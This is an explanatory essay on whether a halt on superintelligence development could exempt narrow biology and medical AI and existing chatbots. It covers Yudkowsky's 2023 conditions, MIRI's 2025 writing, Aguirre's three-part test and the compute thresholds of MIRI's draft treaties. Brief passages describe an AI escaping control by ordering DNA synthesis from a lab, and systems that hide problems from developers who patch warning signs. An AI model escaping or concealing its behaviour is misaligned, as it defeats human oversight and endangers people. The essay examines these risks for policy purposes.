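# Exempting narrow and existing AI from a halt on superintelligence development

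## The 2023 call for a shutdown and its one exception for biology

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has worked since 2001 on the dangers of machines smarter than people. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Since 2023 he and MIRI have called for a worldwide halt to the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would be enforced and would cover the training and research that bring ASI closer. In March 2023 Yudkowsky allowed for a possible exception for systems that work only on biology, and by 2025 MIRI favoured exceptions for medical AI and saw no need to take away chatbots or self-driving cars. The terms of such exceptions matter because a rule loose enough to allow useful AI could also allow the kind that the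 halt is meant to prevent.

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, according to the institute's January update on its mission and strategy (MIRI, 2024). He assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that people would endorse. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that its main research push since 2017 had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research.

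Developers build modern AI by adjusting enormous arrays of numbers until the system performs better, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot read from the numbers what goals, if any, the system has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody knows how to make a very capable system care about human life. They argue that a system far smarter than people that did not care would use up what people need to live and win any contest over it. In their view, engineers could not learn from the first failure, as they normally do, because it would kill everyone. Their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this conclusion in its title, and MIRI's *Can a technology really be stopped?*, one of the book's online resources, applies it to ASI built with anything like modern methods. According to TIME's profile *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he put the chance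 that AI wipes out humanity at 99%. MIRI's staff differ over how much hope to place in alignment research.

AI progress comes from better chips, longer training runs on more of them, and better algorithms. MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* sketches ways to stop all of it: no new AI chips, inspectors in the datacentres that hold the existing ones, and legal limits on research into more efficient methods. MIRI goes this far because nobody knows how capable AI must be before it becomes dangerous. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which run for months to set the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Using the finished model doesn't change the parameters and takes much less hardware. A government could therefore forbid new training and still let people use old models, and MIRI accepts that existing chips could go on running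 systems such as ChatGPT if inspectors monitored them.

A halt could also spare some systems because of what they do. A narrow AI handles one kind of task. Stockfish, Yudkowsky's example, beats any human at chess and can do nothing else. A general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, learns from broad data and can draft a letter, write a program or sit an exam. Yudkowsky's argument concerns general ability, since a system would need skill at persuasion, engineering and strategy together to defeat humanity, and superhuman chess alone would not be enough.

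### The article in TIME

In late March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training anything stronger than GPT-4. On 29 March TIME published Yudkowsky's response, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He thought the pause was better than nothing but declined to sign because the letter asked for too little. He wanted a worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no end date and no exemption for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power allowed for training any system. The cap would fall over the years, because better algorithms can produce more capable systems with the same amount of computation. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, member states should be willing to destroy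 it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In notes added over the next two days, he denied having proposed a nuclear first strike and said he did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

The exception takes up part of one sentence. With "infinite freedom to write laws", Yudkowsky writes, he might exempt AI systems that meet three conditions:

- their developers train them solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology;
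- the training data include no text from the internet;
- training stops before the systems "start talking or planning".

In the same sentence, he says he would "immediately jettison" the exception and tell governments to shut everything down if it even remotely complicated the ban. He does not say what complication he has in mind, but the surrounding lines suggest distrust between countries. He argues that China has to see that the United States is not seeking an advantage. Permitting any category of large training run would give each country a reason to be suspicious of the other's datacentres.

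Yudkowsky chose biology mainly for its potential to enhance human intelligence, rather than for medicine. When asked about the article the day after it appeared, he said that biological AI might help make people smarter, and that he thought smarter people had a real chance of turning out well while a much smarter AI had none. MIRI reported a similar view in its 2024 update, which says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of cognitive ability and should leave the job to enhanced humans. On this view, the exception would have helped the world end the halt safely one day, but Yudkowsky was willing to give it up to keep the ban simple.

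### What the conditions keep out

Yudkowsky does not explain the conditions in the article, but his wider argument and later MIRI writing make their purpose fairly clear. The restriction to biology problems keeps out skills that would make a system dangerous sooner, above all programming and AI research, which a system could use to improve itself or build a successor. The word "solely" also prevents a company from giving a general chatbot extra training on biology and claiming the exception, because the chatbot would keep everything it had learned before.

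Besides facts, internet text contains computer code, long discussions of AI, and people arguing, confiding, lying and being fooled. A model that learns to predict this text has to learn something about the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky would exclude the text to keep the system ignorant of human psychology and of the world outside its task. His wording leaves a gap, since a developer could train on a private library of biology papers and still meet the condition as written. Research papers also reveal much about their authors and the wider world, as MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* later argued.

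The requirement to stop training before the system starts talking or planning limits what it can do, whatever its training data. This limit is necessary because narrow data may not guarantee narrow ability. If developers push a system far enough on hard biological problems, it may acquire general reasoning. Speech would let the system persuade and instruct people. Planning, which means choosing a series of actions to bring about a result, would turn bad goals into harm.

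The condition against planning is probably the most important, because biology is in one respect an odd field to exempt. In Yudkowsky's example of how an AI could escape from the computers that hold it, the AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and builds artificial life from there. A biology system that could plan would be well placed to do this, yet he offers no test for planning. A developer would notice if a system began to produce sentences, but might not notice it planning, because that can happen without any obvious outward sign. Elsewhere in the article, Yudkowsky warns that important thresholds may not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing, which applies to his own exception as well.

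### AlphaFold as a test case

Yudkowsky does not name a system that would qualify. The usual example of narrow AI in biology is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind developed to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can write the chain as a string of letters, but finding its folded shape by experiment can take months or years.

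The second version, AlphaFold 2, starts from the string of letters. It first searches databases for similar proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences (Blopig, *AlphaFold 2 is here*). The alignment gives clues about shape, because positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution often touch in the folded protein. The network processes the alignment together with a table of information on every pair of positions, using each to refine the other over many layers. It then computes the position in space of every atom heavier than hydrogen and passes its answer back through the network to refine it. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the full method.

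AlphaFold 2's developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists have worked out by experiment. The archive held more than 170,000 protein structures at the time, according to the review *Structural biology*. The developers added protein sequences of unknown structure, using structures predicted by an earlier version of the network as the answers. They also had the network fill in hidden parts of the protein alignments, similar to the way language models learn by guessing hidden words.

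DeepMind (2021) reported that AlphaFold's average error in CASP14 was below one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, over the best-fitting 95% of each protein. CASP14 was a 2020 contest in which entrants predicted structures that laboratories had solved but not yet made public. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) describes a free database of the system's predictions, which covers more than 214 million protein sequences.

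AlphaFold 2 meets all of Yudkowsky's conditions. Its developers trained it on one problem in biology. Its training data came from public online databases, but the data are molecular sequences and structures, not human prose. It outputs atomic positions with confidence estimates, so it cannot produce sentences. It also does not choose actions; a scientist supplies the protein and decides what to do with the result.

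The underlying design does not explain why AlphaFold is narrow. *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* describes AlphaFold 2 as a transformer, the type of network that also underlies modern language models. The team did add specialised parts, and Jumper (2024) says in his Nobel lecture slides that the aim after the first version was to find out how to build physics into the network. But AlphaFold 3 needed fewer of these parts. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that they replaced the part that computes the structure with a fairly standard diffusion method, which learns to recover atomic positions from random noise. A regulator who inspected only the architecture would learn little about whether a system was narrow, so Yudkowsky's choice to write conditions about tasks,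 data and behaviour looks sensible.

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions, and it substantially outperformed strong specialised tools in all but one category of test. Its breadth made it more useful, which is a mild concern because it gives developers a reason to keep widening what biological models cover. The system still outputs only molecular structures and would still meet the conditions. AlphaFold shows that a system can be scientifically valuable and fall well inside Yudkowsky's exception, but it is an easy case and is weak evidence about systems that would have to reason about patients or design treatments. AlphaFold may not have needed the exception, because Yudkowsky gives no figure for his cap on computing power and a training run below the cap would have been legal anyway.

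### Services that companies were already running

When the article appeared, millions of people were using ChatGPT, and Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Yudkowsky does not say what should happen to such services. His moratorium and his cap both apply to training, but he also wants every large GPU cluster shut down, and companies can run finished models on the same hardware they use to train new ones. He describes the clusters as the places "where the most powerful AIs are refined", which suggests he was thinking of training. A government that followed the instruction literally would still have closed some of the services.

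He discusses whether people should keep using present systems only in connection with consciousness. Fifty years earlier, he writes, most people aware of the issue would have said that nobody should casually own and use an AI that speaks fluently, claims to be self-aware and demands rights. He thinks society was probably right to go past that point, since current systems are probably imitating such talk, but that nobody could be so sure about a GPT-5. He does not ask anyone to switch off GPT-4. The day after publication he said he was not calling existing systems dangerous, and he mentioned, as one long shot among several, that models at the level of GPT-4 might make public conversation saner. He also worried that a slightly better model could become embedded "everywhere and in everything", making a halt harder to call, politically and technically.

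### From the article to the book

Yudkowsky's next prominent statement, a 2023 TED talk, left out the exception for biology. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* records him proposing an international coalition to ban large training runs, track GPU sales and monitor datacentres. The talk lasted about six minutes, so the omission is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. In January 2024 MIRI described the moratorium in his article as the minimum that governments would need, again without the exception. That May, MIRI (2024) wrote in its communications strategy that its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI also worried that ordinary politics would weaken strong legislation into ineffective compromises, which may help to explain why it did not advertise exemptions.

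The position was broader and firmer by the time the book came out in September 2025. The book proposes a limit on the number of advanced chips that anyone may hold without monitoring, and *Resources for Chapter 13*, part of MIRI's online material for the book, still calls for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time". In 2023 Yudkowsky said he "might" exempt biology, but MIRI now says it favours exemptions for medical AI, provided that the systems have adequate oversight and "steer clear of dangerous generality". It adds that ChatGPT would not have to go away and that the self-driving car industry could continue.

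The reasons had changed too. In 2023 Yudkowsky wanted AI for biology to make humans smarter. MIRI's online argument is about what the public would lose under a ban. People want new medical technology, and MIRI thinks they can have it without superintelligence. MIRI also complains there that governments regulate medicines, housing and nuclear power too heavily, so its support for medical AI fits a general liking for technology it does not consider lethal.

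These passages are less direct evidence of Yudkowsky's own views than the article is, since MIRI credits its communications team with assembling the resources. But they accompany his book, so they seem unlikely to contradict him on such a prominent point. They are also vaguer than his 2023 conditions, because a developer can check whether a training set contains internet text, but MIRI gives no test for "dangerous generality." For AI services in general, MIRI says that the better inspectors can tell what AI chips are doing, the more activities a halt could allow to continue.

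## September 2025: how narrow a medical AI would have to be

MIRI came closest to describing a test for "dangerous generality" in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, published on 15 September 2025. In the note, MIRI imagines that governments have banned frontier AI everywhere except at one international centre, which tries to do as much good as possible and must back off at the first sign of danger. MIRI advises such a centre to shut down. If the centre succeeded in building biomedical AI at or above human level, MIRI expects that most ways of running it would end with everyone dead. But MIRI does not think it can honestly call the project impossible, so it describes how it would try if forced to.

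### The two-stage scheme

The work would begin with an AI too weak to be dangerous, whatever its goals. MIRI's example of such an AI is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The weak AI would read medical papers and rewrite them as bare medical facts in a special-purpose language. A report of a drug trial might become a list of doses, conditions and outcomes. Developers would then train a new AI on those facts alone, so that it learned nothing about human psychology, the world outside medicine or ways to reprogram itself. They would make it more capable in cautious steps and call off the project at the first warning sign. MIRI thinks they might get cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before they had to stop.

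The translation step exists because medical papers also reveal a lot about their authors and the wider world. MIRI would therefore not train even a biology-only system directly on biology papers. This is stricter than Yudkowsky's 2023 condition, which ruled out training on internet text.

MIRI also lists subjects that it guesses would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would. They include programming, computer science, AI research, human psychology, the prediction of individual people, game theory (which deals with conflicts) and decision theory (which a system could use to reason about its own goals). MIRI treats everything the AI needs to know as a safety risk, with some subjects riskier than others, and the aim is to get as much medicine as possible for the least total risk.

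Experiments can partly show whether developers can control what a model learns by controlling its training text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) did roughly the reverse of what MIRI proposes. They removed only medicine from the training text, using it as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical words, and the models learned nothing from predicting them. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did about as well in biology and other subjects as models trained on unfiltered text. Filtering also worked better on larger models. At the largest size, a model trained on all the text needed about one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did.

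This is encouraging for the translation step, but medicine may be an easy subject to remove because nobody can work out the right dose of a drug by reasoning alone. Programming and game theory are closer to logic, and MIRI expects a sufficiently powerful system to deduce programming for itself, as humanity did. Small amounts of text left in the training data also matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

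The stopping rule departs furthest from normal practice. According to MIRI, AI companies respond to a warning sign by trying a dozen patches until it disappears, usually without understanding the cause, and then continue. MIRI argues that this favours systems that hide their problems. It does not list the warning signs, but it says that Claude 3 Opus, a leading Anthropic model of 2024, already showed them routinely, so the project would have to find its cures with a system that behaved less worryingly than that model.

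MIRI says it would trust at most about ten people to run such a project, and it doesn't think presidents and prime ministers should take its word for who they are. It "would prefer not to try at all". This seems hard to reconcile with the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which favours exemptions for medical AI. The two positions are compatible if the exemptions cover modest systems like AlphaFold and the note concerns a push towards AI that rivals human researchers. MIRI does not say how capable a system can be and still count as modest, and much of what patients would want from medical AI probably falls between these two kinds of system.

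### Whether narrow training produces a general system

MIRI doesn't claim that its second AI would stay narrow. "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world," it writes, and a system that keeps improving at medicine will eventually start to infer that world. A treatment's success, for example, can depend on whether patients take their pills, which depends on money, memory and family life. General intelligence also helps with some medical problems, so training that rewards success on them will tend to produce general intelligence.

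The argument is weaker for systems that predict one kind of output. AlphaFold stayed narrow even as it expanded to more kinds of molecules, probably because knowledge of people or programming doesn't help predict the positions of atoms.

Evo 2, a family of models trained almost entirely to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, is a harder case. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested whether it could infer a new rule from examples in its input and apply it without further training. Researchers had seen this ability mainly in language models, and some thought it came from special properties of human language. The team wrote 100 rules for changing one string of eight binary digits into another, such as flipping every digit. They encoded the strings in DNA letters, gave Evo 2 up to 128 worked examples and asked it to transform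 a new string. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples and passed 40% in the two larger models, well above the accuracy of guessing the most common answer.

So a model can learn an abstract skill from data that contain no human language. This supports MIRI's position and counts against the idea that removing text is enough to keep a system narrow. But the skill is modest. The puzzles are tiny, the models failed more than half of them, and the 40-billion-parameter version did hardly any better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Evo 2 was also a large project by the standards of biology. Its biggest version took about 2.25 × 10^24 arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) to train, which is comparable to a mid-sized language model.

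Most of the evidence on systems that reason about medicine comes from models that started out general. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 such systems, all built on small general-purpose language models. The tasks were to explain how a genetic variant leads to disease, to pick the best target for a drug, and to predict what a protein does. The team tested each model on the kinds of material it was trained on and on new kinds, such as a liver cancer absent from its training data.

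Training on worked examples made the models more specialised. On the genetic task, one model's accuracy on familiar biological pathways rose from about 68% to 90% over 16 passes through the data. On unfamiliar pathways, it peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell back to 68% by the 32nd. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of imitation, then added about five percentage points on the unfamiliar pathways. Developers who want help with diseases that nobody understands need a system that can handle unfamiliar problems, so they have a reason to choose training that broadens its abilities. MIRI describes roughly this pressure, although Fesser and colleagues looked for breadth only within biology.

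Other researchers have tested whether training in one subject improves a model in others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models that had gone through reinforcement learning with their earlier versions. Scores rose by about 3% on the subjects they were trained in and fell by about 3% on the rest, which suggests that broad ability does not come automatically. But when the team trained a small model on one subject area at a time, gains in less structured subjects such as law and medicine carried over to maths and programming, though not the reverse. This is troubling for MIRI because programming is one of the subjects it most wants to keep out. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar effect when a small model was trained on science data. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose by about 27 points, and it also improved at maths.

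All of these models had already been trained on broad text, so the extra training may have drawn out ability that was already there. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. It found that training in other subjects improved performance a lot in maths, programming and science, but only a little on logic puzzles and other material less common in the original text. MIRI's second AI would have no such existing ability to draw out. None of these experiments trains a medical reasoner from scratch on stripped facts or uses a model anywhere near the size that worries MIRI. Sceptics, medical and non-medical, seem to find MIRI's claim about medical reasoning plausible only as a claim about the long run, and the experiments provide little evidence about how soon the trouble would start.

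### Aguirre's three-part test

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) draws the line differently. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He thinks the worst danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy (acting without help), high generality (handling many kinds of task) and high intelligence (doing the tasks well). A system is easier to control if it lacks one of these, and easier still if it lacks two.

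Aguirre would enforce the test mainly through liability. Companies that build or run a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless, and in some cases their executives would face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or by giving strong enough guarantees of safety and control. A self-driving car acts on its own but does only one thing, so it would stay under ordinary regulation. Aguirre would also set hard limits on computation, with initial limits of 10^27 FLOP for the total used to produce any model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it.

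This allows far more in medicine than MIRI's scheme does. An assistant that had read every biology paper and most of the internet could qualify as passive if it only answered researchers' questions. MIRI would object that the assistant had also learned psychology, programming and game theory. Aguirre even expects developers to use perhaps half of their limited computing power for general training and the rest to make the system superhuman at a narrower range of tasks.

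Aguirre concedes much of MIRI's point in his footnotes. He writes that pushing hard on any of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A language model becomes an agent when someone wraps it in software that carries out its suggestions, so a regulator could not confirm that a system was passive by examining the model alone. Aguirre also notes that driving looks like a narrow task, but doing it reliably takes extensive knowledge of the real world.

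In another footnote, Aguirre proposes heavier regulation for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive. Such a system could help a person make a dangerous virus even if it never escaped human control. An exemption for biology would have to address that risk separately, because the three-part test mostly concerns AI that acts on its own.

### The medical progress that a halt would give up

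About 150,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that better medicine might prevent. Opponents of a halt argue that AI able to do everything a biomedical researcher does would in effect increase the number of top researchers from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, and might bring cures a century sooner. They think narrow tools cannot replace such AI. A protein predictor helps with one step of drug discovery, whereas general agents could also plan the experiments, organise the trials and work out how to manufacture the drug. New treatments also often depend on progress outside medicine. Hospitals could not have had MRI scanners without an industry to supply liquid helium, however much anyone had spent on medical research. If agents are useful because they are broad and can act unaided, a rule that removes the danger will also remove most of the benefit.

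A person can accept this argument and still want a halt. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer and that this is a real loss, but he thinks humanity can wait until AI is safe and that almost everyone will still benefit. "Almost everyone" is hard to defend if the wait is long. At the present rate, more than a billion people would die in 20 years, though no AI would have saved all of them. The case for accepting the delay depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, and MIRI thinks it is close to certain.

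In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky (2026) instead disputes the size of the benefit. She is a physician who works at the Future of Life Institute, so her view is not independent of Aguirre's. She argues that a shortage of intelligence isn't holding cancer treatment back. By some estimates, the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, yet drug approvals in the United States have stayed flat for decades. After her father was diagnosed in 2011 with the oesophageal cancer that killed him, she found a five-year survival rate of 20%. Fourteen years later it was 21.9%.

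In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, Javorsky describes what she thinks holds treatment back. More than 90% of the treatments that work in mice fail in people. Most cancer trials need to follow patients for five or six years. AI can produce more candidate drugs, but not more patients to test them on. Some promising antibiotics never reach the market because doctors use new ones sparingly and the makers can't earn enough. She would put the money into data and specialised tools, such as models that read mammograms or predict whether a drug is toxic. She says cancer research has nothing comparable to the archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold. She cites UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for some 20 years, as the example to follow.

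People outside her institute share the concern about data. Alicia Zhou (2026), in *AI can unlock cancer's complexities*, says scattered datasets keep machine learning from producing breakthroughs in immunotherapy, which uses the immune system against tumours. Zhou heads the Cancer Research Institute, a charity that funds such work. Fortune (2025), reporting on a billion-dollar American plan for AI supercomputers, also called data a bigger bottleneck than computing power.

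Javorsky's evidence shows that intelligence alone is not enough, but not that more of it would help only a little. The growth of medical knowledge is a poor measure of how well anyone can use it, and five-year survival rates describe people diagnosed years ago, so they cannot show the effects of recent AI. Her opponents agree that better medical AI alone would not cure cancer, but they think general agents could remove many of the other obstacles, which she doubts. Agents might well recruit patients faster or make a factory cheaper, but they couldn't shorten the wait to learn whether a drug had worked against a slow disease unless someone found an early sign to measure instead. Javorsky wants AI to look for such signs and to take over administrative work, which by some estimates wastes 30 to 40% of American health spending. An ordinary chatbot suits that administrative work better than a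 specialized medical model, and a halt that left existing chatbots running would still allow it.

By late 2026 the best-known scientific results from general models were in mathematics. This fits Javorsky's view that AI will do best where the rules are complete and feedback is quick. She credits progress in medicine to scientists who build bespoke models on curated data, not to ChatGPT. In biology, however, the line between general and specialised systems had blurred. Each system that Fesser and colleagues studied joins a general language model, which reads the question and reasons in words, to a network trained on DNA, RNA or proteins. The team tested these systems on benchmark questions, so the results do not show that general models bring cures closer. They do suggest that a halt would set medicine back less if researchers could keep adapting existing general models. MIRI's two-stage scheme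 would rule this out, while Aguirre's test would mostly allow it.

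## The draft agreements of 2025: thresholds, carve-outs and permitted research

MIRI has twice written its exemptions in legal language. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an example of what governments might sign. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues reworked it for MIRI's Technical Governance Team in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both would regulate a new system mainly by how much computation its training takes, regardless of the system's purpose.

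A developer may use up to 10^22 FLOP to train a system without approval. Above that level, which the November agreement calls the Monitored Threshold, the developer must report the run in advance and obtain approval, and an international agency may monitor it. Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, both drafts prohibit training unless the agency grants a specific exemption, or carve-out. The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23 FLOP.

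Both drafts define a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, so the definition covers protein models as well as chatbots. Under both, anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is legally presumed to be trying to create ASI, including a laboratory that trains a very large DNA model.

The Strict Threshold is slightly below the computation used to train some models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as "an available proxy". They set the limit low partly because algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate,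 a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. Both drafts therefore restrict research as well as training.

### The 16-chip limit

Enforcement depends on finding the chips, so any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, must sit in a declared facility where inspectors can check its use. Smaller clusters may stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the November agreement compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

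At half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, 10^23 in about ten weeks and 10^24 in two years. A secret run above the Strict Threshold would therefore be impractical with 16 chips, but one in the monitored range would be much more feasible.

According to a note in the website draft, the book gives eight chips, half this number, as a clearly safe limit. Scher (2025) also used eight in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that August on an earlier version. Eight chips would need about 15 days to reach the Monitored Threshold and four years to reach the Strict one. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because inspectors would struggle to find smaller clusters, and they accept that the agency might have to lower the limit to eight.

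### Who grants the exemptions

Under Article IV of both drafts, carve-outs could cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and anything else the agency's director-general considers safe. A carve-out can allow supervised training above the Strict Threshold. It can also create a presumption that the agency will approve runs between the two thresholds.

In the website draft, each carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of a 15-country executive council. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none of them has a veto. In the November agreement, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) can grant carve-outs without a vote, but the United States or China can veto any of them. Routine permissions might come faster this way, but either government could block a drug-design model from a company in the other country to protect its own industry. The veto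 also lets either government drop an exemption it distrusts without reopening the whole agreement, much as Yudkowsky was ready in 2023 to drop his exception for biology if it complicated the ban.

Mid-sized runs are harder to start under the November agreement than under the website draft. The website draft treated a run as approved if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. The November agreement requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side can refuse or demand changes. Both drafts would give agency staff supervised access to the training data, which in medicine could include patient records and trade secrets. Under the website draft, the agency would have kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. The CTB would share that information with both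 governments, though its inspectors could not take data away.

The November agreement also adds an AI Technique Whitelist, the CTB's list of approved training methods. Runs above the Monitored Threshold could use only methods on the list, and inspectors would check the code before training began.

The November agreement permits more research than the website draft. Article VIII of the website draft restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make AI more capable, or more efficient to develop or use. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and it makes no exception for application-specific research. The November agreement restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make compliance harder to verify. Application-specific research is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general cognitive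 abilities. Its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and robotics for specific tasks.

The commentary by Scher and colleagues is stricter than the article. They write that the ban would have to cover all research that might make AIs more efficient to train, which could include a good deal of work on medical models. A division of the CTB would decide doubtful cases and could later change which research is banned. The limits on training would apply even to permitted research, so a team allowed to study drug discovery would still need a carve-out to train a large model for it.

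### Which rules biology models would face

Existing biology models could stay in use, but a new model of the same size would have to meet the training rules. Published figures for training compute are incomplete. Biohub's *ESM3* gives a total for the model of that name, which works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. Basecamp Research (2026) gives one for the largest of its EDEN models, which learn from DNA and design gene therapies. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports the DNA model's size and the amount of training data. A standard rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each DNA letter, then gives an estimate of the total.

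AlphaFold's figure is the least certain. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* says Evo 2 used about 150 times as much computation as AlphaFold, but doesn't specify which version of AlphaFold.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Rule for a new run of this size |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | About 1.5 × 10^22 | Close to the Monitored Threshold |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | About 1 × 10^23 | Needs approval and may face monitoring |
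| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Just over 1 × 10^24 | Needs a carve-out |
| EDEN, largest version | 1.95 × 10^24 | Needs a carve-out |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Needs a carve-out |

AlphaFold is so close to the lower threshold that AlphaFold 2 could have gone unmonitored while AlphaFold 3 needed approval. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much computation as specialised models such as AlphaFold. If ESM3 is typical of the top models, the largest specialised models would use about 10^23 FLOP, which is well inside the monitored range and well below the prohibition threshold.

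The two versions of Evo 2 fall on opposite sides of the Strict Threshold, so the smaller would need only the inspectors' approval, while the larger would need an exemption from the ban. The difference between them may not matter much for safety, because in tests by Breslow and colleagues the smaller version inferred abstract rules from examples almost as well as the larger one.

Most biology models are far smaller than these. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and universities built the great majority. The minority with estimates of training computation used between 10^17 and about 10^24 FLOP. Many biology models would probably need no permission, so the carve-out for medical technology would matter mainly to a handful of the largest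 biology projects and to anyone who wanted to train a new general model for medicine.

### Whether computation is a good measure of danger

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to fail. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of Pixelfly, a method that greatly reduces the computation needed to train an image-recognition model without reducing its accuracy. The paper notes that most well-known commercial developers do not disclose how much computation they use, so outsiders have to estimate it.

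Biology models are another good example for the critics. Evo 2, which reads and writes DNA, took a similar amount of computation to train as DeepSeek-V3, which can write essays and computer programs. Epoch AI considers biology models to be constrained more by data than by computation. A threshold that fits language models will therefore tend to be too strict for large biology models, and the drafts' only remedy is their carve-outs.

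MIRI worries more about the opposite error, in which a dangerous model falls below the threshold. Scher and colleagues cite Hooker and leave a full discussion of compute thresholds aside, but their agreement answers part of the criticism. Inspectors would measure computation at the facility instead of relying on voluntary disclosure. The research ban and the Whitelist would slow the spread of methods like Pixelfly. The CTB could test models from the monitored range to see whether they were becoming more capable than expected for their size. If they were, its director-general could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would need American and Chinese approval to last beyond 30 days.

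Hooker's argument is therefore stronger against a law that sets a compute threshold without restricting research, as the European Union does at 10^25 FLOP. For the November agreement, the argument shows how much the plan depends on its research ban. In his August talk, Scher described checking that ban as one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to interview researchers, track their employment and hope for whistleblowers to find out about a new algorithm.

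### Methods that spread from narrow tools to general ones

A research team building a tool for one purpose can invent a method that works for many. For Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues used a new network design, StripedHyena 2, that combines several ways of relating distant parts of a sequence. At 40 billion parameters, it trained up to 1.3 times as fast as a well-optimised transformer on stretches of 16,000 DNA letters, and up to three times as fast on stretches of a million. The team released the training code with the model. If the gain carried over to language, a chatbot developer could do more training on the same chips.

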